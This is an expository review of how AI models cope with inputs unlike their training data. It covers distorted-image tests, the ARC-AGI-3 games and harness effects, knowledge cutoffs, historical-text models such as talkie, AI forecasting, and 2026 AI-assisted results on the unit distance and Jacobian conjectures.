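FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two collections' average lists, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The distance is zero if the two collections have the same averages and variation. It was about 70 between LAION and the new test, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

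One collection can contain images like those in another even when the distance between the two collections is large. If one LAION image in 10,000 were a photographic mosaic, the averages would barely change, but a collection of 400 million images would contain 40,000 mosaics. Mosaics and "glitch art" are established styles, and a publicly available glitch program inspired Li and colleagues' own version. Their distortions are probably rare on the web, but some likely appear there.

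Even so, the results count against the simplest form of the coverage explanation, in which a web-trained model fails wherever the web has few or no examples. A CLIP model pretrained on 2 billion LAION images and fine-tuned on ImageNet averaged 57.3%, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9%. The results are still consistent with a weaker form of the explanation. The web has many pictures with uneven lighting or partly hidden objects, and a model might combine what it learned from them, as CLIP did when other art styles helped it to recognise sketches.

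Web-scale data also explain only part of the high scores. EVA-G's developers pretrained it on about 30 million images by hiding parts of each image and training the network to fill them in. Li and colleagues suggest that this training may help with stickers and shapes, which also hide parts of the picture. A medium-sized network pretrained on a larger labelled version of ImageNet scored 47.1%, compared with 36.4% for a CLIP network of similar size pretrained on LAION, although the CLIP network divided images into coarser patches.

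#### What fine-tuning may have contributed

The top models had an advantage over the human participants because their developers had fine-tuned them on ImageNet's training photographs, which come from the same source as the test pictures. This taught the models the classes and the backgrounds that usually accompany them. At the greatest strength, stickers covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some models used the remaining background. The models and the people also tended to make mistakes on different images, which suggests that they relied on different clues.

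Li and colleagues tested the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning them for the task. The models averaged 54.1% and 50.2%, above the average person's 47.0% but below the best human scores. Fine-tuning on ImageNet may therefore explain some of the fine-tuned models' lead over the best people, but a model can apparently match the average person without it.

Broad training gave one CLIP model a good start on an unfamiliar distortion, but training on examples of that distortion made it much more accurate. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on over 336,000 distorted images, and its accuracy on the vertical-line distortion rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. The distorted images therefore still contained enough information to identify most objects, but the model could not use much of it before fine-tuning.

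### Hard examples can look like unfamiliar ones

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, seem to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They asked ten models that process images and text whether particular objects were in a picture. The models answered 85% to 93% of these yes-or-no questions correctly on ordinary examples, but 58% to 69% on the hardest set, where guessing would give 50%. Some models fell below 50% on questions whose correct answer was "yes".

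The pictures are not exotic, however. They come from well-known public collections of everyday scenes and city streets, and most show common objects. Lin and colleagues selected objects that annotators had marked in a picture but that CLIP or a similar model, BLIP-2, had trouble matching to it. An object qualified if its match score S was below 0.05, or if another label scored higher:

S(x, c) − max S(x, c′) < 0

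Here x is the picture, c is the object's name and c′ ranges over the other names. The hardest set contains objects that both models flagged.

This procedure favors difficult examples. A bottle at the back of a cluttered kitchen is hard to spot, even for a model trained on many pictures of kitchens. As written, the second condition can even flag a clearly visible object because something else in the picture scores higher. Two models had already done poorly on these examples, so other models trained in similar ways were likely to do poorly too.

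Lin and colleagues argue that inconspicuous objects are out of distribution because training focuses on the main subject of a picture. They estimate that matching image-text pairs are very rare in the training data of open models. But a model can learn what a bottle looks like from other photographs, so a missing pair does not make the scene unfamiliar. For models with secret training data, Lin and colleagues treat the drop in accuracy as evidence of novelty, which is circular if the question is whether novelty causes the drop. OODBench is better evidence that models overlook inconspicuous objects than that they fail in new situations.

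Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. It raised Gemini's accuracy on the hardest set from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary examples from 92.0% to 78.1%.

### Signs of unfamiliarity inside a model

A measure that does not depend on wrong answers would avoid the circularity. *At the Edge of Understanding* looks for one in the internal activity of language models. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct that activity from a few "concepts" chosen from thousands. Unfamiliar text should require more concepts than familiar text, leave a larger reconstruction error, or both.

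The paper combines the two signs in an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

In the first term, x is the model's activity for one token, Dz is the reconstruction, and s is the median error on the autoencoder's training data. In the second term, zᵢ is the strength of concept i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples where it was active. Rare concepts raise the score, because a concept active in 1% of examples has a weight of about 4.6, while one active in half of them has a weight of 0.

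The cleanest test used the small model trained on typo-free stories. When every word contained a typo, one of its middle layers activated nearly 30% more concepts than for normal text. Typos in half the words raised the average energy score from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of normal text, so it would often be unclear from one passage's score whether it contained typos. The score was still useful for choosing training data, because fine-tuning on high-scoring passages prepared the model for typos better than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring ones.

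The results for large models are harder to interpret. When 5% of the words in multiple-choice exam questions had typos, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the autoencoder detected extra concepts. The reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though it usually seemed to notice the typos. But unlike the small model, these models must have seen typos in training, because the web is full of them. Memorised questions may also explain part of the drop, because the effect was somewhat weaker on a version of the exam designed to exclude questions that models had seen in training.

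The energy score also measures distance from the autoencoder's training data, which for Llama came from a collection of a million chatbot conversations. An exam question might score high because it does not resemble a chat, even if Llama's pretraining data included thousands of exam questions. The method can therefore detect unusual internal activity in a foundation model, but it cannot show whether pretraining covered the input.

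### Games without instructions

Game designers can create new situations more directly by inventing rules. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 original games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, had argued that deep networks handle only inputs close to their training data.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to discover what the controls do and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or real-world symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

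The designers avoided similarities to existing video games and compared their own games with one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions joined together. The designers kept 110 of the games private and gave them rules that overlap little with those of the 25 public games.

This caution comes from experience with the foundation's earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must find the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. The official test items were private, but the public ones had the same format, and puzzles of this kind were in the training data of Gemini 3 Deep Think. When the foundation gave the model grids of numbers, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours those numbers stand for in the puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither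 the benchmark nor its colours.

#### The human baseline

The score for a level depends on the number of actions a model needs to complete it:

score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model takes, and h is the human baseline, the median among people who completed the level. A model scores 1% if it takes 100 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10. The foundation caps the score slightly above 100% and gives later levels more weight.

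The foundation tested more than 450 members of the public and reports that humans score 100%, which means that at least two people beat each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded, and the private games are harder. The baseline for each level includes only people who completed it, so a model has to match successful players rather than the average participant.

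#### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, the four leading models in the paper scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. The models misunderstood the games badly, but the scores understate what they achieved. In a game with five levels, a model that completed the first two with five times as many actions as people needed would score only 0.8%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often mistook a new game for a famous one, such as Tetris or Pong, much as familiar combinations had misled the small models in the letter experiments. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about key combinations as Breakout. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game with a wrong theory of what clicking did, kept the theory and failed the second level.

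Scores then rose within months, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Smaller models have not kept up. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model that does well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles may still do poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

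Part of the rise came from changes to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information it keeps between moves. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

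The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% with the standard harness. The fair comparison is therefore with Astra's 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in two months. The score listed for GPT-6 matches its result with the adapter, and the November scores may come from similar set-ups.

In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not win by trying moves at random. With the standard harness, Astra recorded the positions of objects and its plans in its notes, using a compact notation it had invented for the game.

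Developers may have trained their models on the public games or on imitations of them. The foundation had warned that this could raise scores. There is no direct evidence that they did, but such training would make the type of game familiar even if each private game was new. The results are therefore strong evidence that the best models can work out new rules, but weaker evidence that they can handle new kinds of situations.

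A player of ARC-AGI-3 can press a key and see what happens, whereas the models in the letter experiments had no way to learn what an unfamiliar symbol meant. A model that can experiment does not need training data that describe the situation, as long as training has taught it how to investigate.

### Driverless cars at a freeway closure

ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. Mistakes in the games also do little harm, so a model can learn by trial and error, whereas a driverless car cannot safely learn what a roadblock means by driving into it.

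In November 2026, several of Waymo's driverless cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) also reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, in which the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

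A foundation model is central to Waymo's system. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with a fast part that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower part, trained with Google's Gemini, that helps to interpret rare scenes. A separate layer checks the planned path. A mistake at a closure could start in any of these, or in the car's map, so the incident is weak evidence about pretraining in particular. It is also unclear whether the scene was new, because Waymo's cars have passed many construction sites and this one may have combined familiar parts in an unusual way.

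A model can do well on average and still fail like this because rare situations have little effect on an average. Suppose that human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over 270 million miles, and that driverless cars have 180, which is 82% fewer. Now suppose that the cars also mishandle every road closure of a certain kind, that they meet one every million miles, and that one in 100 of these mistakes injures someone. The cars would make 270 more mistakes but have only about three more injury crashes, so the reduction would still be nearly 82%.

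The November mistakes would not count in that measure because they injured nobody. They also involved several cars at once. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread the same scene in the same way, whereas human drivers differ more from one another, so a single gap in the system's abilities can affect many cars on the same day.

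## What happens when the world changes after training ends?

A language model's knowledge starts to go out of date when its training data end. Broader training cannot prevent this, because the data cannot cover later events. Giving the model current documents, such as web search results, can make up for much of the missing knowledge. With such documents, the best AI systems of late 2026 forecast events about as accurately as expert human forecasters.

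A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data end. After that date, new facts emerge, such as the result of an election, and so do new concepts, such as COVID-19, a word that no text contained before the pandemic. The answers to some old questions also change, which is called concept shift.

Suppose a model's training data end in September 2017 and a user later asks, "Who is the prime minister of New Zealand?" The correct answer was Bill English when the data ended, but Jacinda Ardern took office the following month. The question doesn't indicate that the answer has changed, and training on ten times as much text from before the cutoff would only make the model more confident in the old answer. Recognising a pencil sketch of a teapot is different because the correct label has always been "teapot", so earlier sketches could have taught the model to recognise it.

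Broad training can still teach a model how quickly such answers become outdated. If an office gets a new holder in one year out of five, the last known holder has a 0.8², or 64%, chance of still holding it after two years. To use this rate, a model also needs the age of its information. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) found that models often give the right current answer with the wrong date, for example when asked whether a tradition is on UNESCO's heritage list.

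### How quickly models go out of date

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of language models that differed only in the age of their training text. They trained one model in each pair on text up to September 2017 and the other on the same amount of text, including articles from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well both models predicted other articles from those two years.

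The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Text | Model with recent text | Model with text up to September 2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
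| Abstracts of scientific papers | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap grew as the test articles moved further from the cutoff. Predictions of names and numbers got worse fastest, and predictions on politics and sport got worse faster than those on lifestyle topics. A model with 60% more parameters had lower perplexity overall but went out of date at the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent text predicted the news better than the larger model trained without it.

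The effect on practical tasks varies much more. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on labelled examples from different periods and tested each version on the same sets of earlier and later examples. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's examples that a model finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. When the task was to identify a politician's party from a tweet, the score fell by 7.72 points for each year between the training and test data, or about 40 points over five years. When the task was to predict the star rating of a restaurant review, it fell by only 0.26 points a year.

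Some of the loss on political tweets probably came from label shift. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate changes in language from changes in the task itself.

### What newer text repairs

A model can often handle a new word once the word has appeared in its prompt. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that had become much more common since the cutoff, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The outdated news model had a perplexity of 695 on the first use of such a word in an article, but only 76 on the second use if it could still look back at the first. It could copy the word from the earlier use, much as Song and colleagues' small network copied repeated sequences.

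When Lazaridou and colleagues asked who held various government posts in 2019, models with older training data did much worse. But when they gave models a news article from 2009 and asked questions about it, a model trained on text up to 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on text up to 2009. Web search relies on the same ability to answer from a newer document. The test was easier than web search, though, because the researchers supplied the right article and the model could copy the answer from it. A model that searches the web must first detect that its answer may be out of date, then find a reliable page.

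Continued training on new text helps less consistently. Lazaridou and colleagues updated their models as each new batch of articles arrived. Perplexity fell by about 40% on the new words, but only from 22.45 to 22.17 on news as a whole. On scientific abstracts, the updated model overtook the one trained on recent text from the start. The updates also made the models forget older material. Luu and colleagues found that continued pretraining on text from the target year brought small gains compared with those from fine-tuning on labelled examples from that year. New text can teach a model new names and topics without showing it how they relate to the labels.

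These experiments used small models from 2021 or earlier. Current systems are far better at using long documents and searching the web, so they may fail in different ways. But a system still has no information about a change that appears in neither its training data nor the documents it receives.

### Models trained only on old text

Little has happened since a modern model's training cutoff, which makes the effects of time hard to study. Some researchers therefore train models only on old text, so they can test them on a century of later events and inventions.

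The largest experiment of this kind so far used talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, which has the same design, on 260 billion tokens of modern web pages.

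Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising it found them. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, most markedly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The measure, bits per byte, is

surprise = −log₂(p) / n

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole description and n is its length in bytes, which for plain English is the number of characters.

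Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test with 2,344 dated events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. They trained their own 7.24-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on a 54-billion-token collection of text from before 1914. They also tested talkie, several smaller historical models and the modern Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Cutoff | Surprise at earlier events | Surprise at later events | Increase |
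|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 19% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 40% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 42% |

For a 100-character description, talkie's increase means the model assigns the text a probability about 100 trillion times lower. Llama's surprise stayed roughly level across the same decades, so talkie's increase isn't simply due to later events being harder to describe. Llama also had a large increase after its own cutoff, but that figure comes from only 38 events.

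However, a model's surprise at a description depends heavily on the vocabulary used. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. The largest model's surprise at the Polish for "second world war" was only 0.73 bits per byte, because each of the words was ordinary in 1900. Its surprise at "NKWD", the Polish name for the Soviet secret police, was 8.17 bits per byte. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model predicted an event, and a high one may only reflect an unfamiliar name.

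Kocur's model also interpreted new concepts as old ones. When asked to complete a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the date as 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, as if the union were between royal houses. GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake when it treated an unfamiliar game as Breakout.

#### Leakage from later years

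Keeping later text out of these models has proved difficult. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, which came after 1930, as well as some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information can come from misdated documents, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. It does not always show in a model's answers. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie answered that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away".

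Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library catalogues that give only the year a series began. The fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 leaked into the model, probably from a later volume of a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into an earlier version, probably from a congressional journal that started in 1789.

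They also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and correct further details for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and for almost none after it. Under a looser standard that required only some correct detail, it scored 53.3% on earlier events and 0.9% on later ones. By the strict standard, the best version of TypewriterLM scored 6.2% on earlier events and 0.1% on later ones. Leakage therefore seems small, but the test probably misses some of it, since the models could not recall most of the earlier events either.

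#### Learning Python from examples

Python dates from 1991, so it can be used to test whether models trained only on older text can apply their skills to something that text never described. Levine and colleagues showed models a few Python functions in the prompt and asked them to write others, using problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

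The models trained on old text did far worse than web-trained models of the same design, though they improved slowly with scale. Levine and colleagues published the results as a chart without exact percentages. Its axis ends at 25%, so even the web-trained models apparently solved no more than about a quarter of the problems. Every correct program from the models trained on old text was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

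In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. The task was to write the decoding function, which talkie did by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that the model understood inverse functions. That is possible, but a model that made small random changes to the example would also sometimes succeed if given 100 attempts.

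This result favours the coverage explanation over the idea that broad training teaches general skills, but the models were small by 2026 standards and their data were poor, because old books and newspapers exist only on paper and scanning software makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, a model trained on ordinary scanned text learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. On general tests, talkie also scored below its web-trained twin. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge, and the two models did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic.

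### Modern models and the past

The shift can also be toward older language. Luo and colleagues rewrote 2,048 questions about everyday activities in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The modern model Qwen3-4B scored 66.2% on the questions in modern English and 54.0% on the rewritten ones, while TypewriterLM rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. The rewritten questions are unlikely to have been simply harder, since TypewriterLM did better on them.

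*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write as people did between 1831 and 1930. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts, and each specifies a point of view. In one, the model must say how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, answering as an Indian nationalist historian might have in 1922. The question is based on a historian who wrote that Indians themselves had introduced Western education before Macaulay's famous memorandum.

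The results depended on the test method. When Underwood and colleagues compared the probabilities that seven open models assigned to possible answers, talkie did best. It ranked the authentic answer first on 39.5% of fill-in-the-gap questions, compared with 18.2% for its web-trained twin. But when models wrote their own answers, the modern commercial models did far better. On the writing tasks, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, while the chat version of talkie scored 32.9. Authentic answers average 90 on this scale.

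Much of talkie's low score is probably due to its smaller size and weaker skill at following instructions. The commercial models also had the advantage that the web contains much old writing and commentary on it, while talkie has no comparable data about the future. The commercial models had probably not memorised the test texts, since Underwood and colleagues avoided famous books and four modern models failed all 240 attempts to fill in obscure names from the texts used. Their remaining weakness was caricature, such as overusing "thee" and "thou" in dialogue.

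### Forecasting events that have not happened

When a forecasting test uses questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, the training data cannot contain the answers, as Epoch AI points out. Tests on past events are more vulnerable to leakage, because a system with web search may find pages from after the supposed date of the forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one system that slightly outperformed the best human forecasters on past questions, although 1.65% of its search results contained such later information.

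Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The usual human standard is the superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from series such as economic statistics and share prices, and market questions come from prediction platforms. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 points ahead of the best models, equal to about a year of AI progress. By July, the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant,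 according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, combined several models with web searches and was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

The comparison is indirect, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. On market questions, forecasters can also see the current market price and copy it. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of ForecastBench's forecasters had done worse than the market price and that none, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten it. Market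 questions may therefore not be a good test of independent judgement for people either.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, provides a more direct comparison because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the lead had been 20.03 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places.

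These results show that AI systems can reason well about events after their cutoffs, but many such events closely resemble earlier ones. Suppose that a central bank leaves interest rates unchanged at 80% of its meetings. A forecaster who always gives an 80% chance of no change will have a Brier score of 0.16, much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, without understanding the economy. Systems that search the web also receive facts from after their cutoffs, so their success does not show that pretraining alone prepared them for the future.

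If a model could accurately forecast events without close precedents, and do so without seeing market prices, that would be stronger evidence that it can reason beyond its training data. Such events are hard to use as a test because each happens only once. If a model gives a war a 10% chance and the war breaks out, the forecast may still have been reasonable, so researchers would need many such events to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

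## Can models solve problems harder than any that people have solved?

Models can do this in mathematics. In 2026, AI models helped settle dozens of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. There is much less evidence about work whose results are hard to check.

Most of the tests described so far had known answers. Olympiad problems do too, though they are hard, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out. An open problem may look familiar because it uses the ordinary vocabulary of its field, but it has no human solution for a model to learn from or for a grader to check against.

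A problem listed as open may already have a solution in the literature. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of problems, and AI tools helped move about 100 of them into the "solved" column of a website that tracks them. Scientific American reports that most of this help was a kind of literature search, though in at least two cases a model constructed an original proof with little human input. Famous problems are much less likely to have overlooked solutions, because specialists would have noticed them.

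### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a better arrangement and conjectured that nobody could improve on it much. In his conjecture, the number of pairs grows no faster than n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

His arrangement is also a square grid, but it uses a longer distance. Two grid points are √65 apart if one is 1 step across and 8 up from the other, or 4 across and 7 up, because 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65. Swapping or reversing the steps gives 16 directions, so a point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at this distance. If the grid shrinks by a factor of √65, these distances become 1, so about 8n pairs are at distance 1.

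There are so many directions because 65 = 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each additional prime of this kind doubles the number of directions but also lengthens the distance, so the grid must be much larger. The exponent therefore falls back towards 1 as n grows.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain a simplified version of the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The points of a grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with larger number systems called number fields. Each field has a degree, which is 2 for the field containing the Gaussian integers. Erdős had used more primes within a fixed number system, but the model used fields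 of increasing degree while keeping the primes fixed.

In suitable fields, a single prime such as 101 splits into more and more factors as the degree grows, and these factors supply more directions. The points form a lattice in a space of f complex dimensions, where f is half the degree, and the last step projects them onto a plane. Roughly, there are N = A^f points, each with B^f neighbours at unit distance, where A and B are constants greater than 1. The number of pairs is then about

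(AB)^f = N^(1 + log B / log A)

The extra exponent, log B / log A, does not depend on f, so it does not shrink as the number of points grows. If A were 1,000 and B were 2, the exponent would be about 0.1. In the simplified proof it is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed amount above zero disproves the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, later showed that 0.014 is possible.

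#### How hard was it?

Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. The proof needs number fields whose degree grows while another measure of their size stays bounded, and Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build them. Letting the degree grow was new for this problem, though Jacob Tsimerman had considered it while looking for a counterexample and found it too intimidating to pursue. Sawin points out that in any fixed field the method gives only Erdős's original bound, so there was no sign that changing fields would help.

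Most experts believed the conjecture, so the model's training text probably favored the wrong answer. According to Arul Shankar, the model still devoted most of its reasoning to trying to construct a counterexample.

Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how much help an expert would need to find it:

difficulty = 2^k + t

Here k is the length in bits of the shortest series of hints that would be enough, and t is the time the expert would then need. "Look for a counterexample" might count as a single bit, although it would have been worth more here because so few people expected one. Gowers guesses the whole series would be fairly short. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the mathematicians who checked the proof could have found a counterexample themselves in a similar amount of time, if someone had assembled them and asked for one.

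The Decoder reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted the proof's main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

The Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) dates to 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials. Suppose such a map turns three numbers into three others. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume around each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, no two inputs close to that point share an output. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two inputs share an output, however far apart they are.

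In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable. If the inputs are z₁, z₂ and z₃, and s stands for 1 + z₁z₂, the three outputs are

s³z₃ + z₂²s(3s + 1)

z₂ + 3z₁s²z₃ + 3z₁z₂²(3s + 1)

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

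The map is easy to check but would have been very hard to find by trying formulas at random. On his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao compares the number of conditions with the number of coefficients one can adjust. A general map of this degree has 360 coefficients, while 1,329 coefficients of its determinant must vanish to make the determinant constant. (Tao's post has 120 and 1,299. The first figure covers only one of the three polynomials, and the second is a slip.)

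Other people then found a geometric account, which Tao explains. The map amounts to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same cubic.

Other mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it independently, using the proof software Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, so people still chose the problem.

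### From counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis

Results since OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture do not support the view that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Gowers had been relieved to learn that the model disproved the conjecture instead of proving it, because he thought a proof would need a major new idea, whereas a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

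The same analysis counted 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any year was four.

Many of these results came in October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the problems are fully solved and another 27% in special cases. Only 78 of the results, or 21%, are counterexamples.

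One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Before that, nobody had ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The positions of the zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis states that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. On 20 November, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes the formal proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

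The unit distance conjecture may have gone unsolved because people neglected it, but generations of number theorists had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Its proof is therefore much better evidence that models can help solve problems that people have not managed to solve alone.

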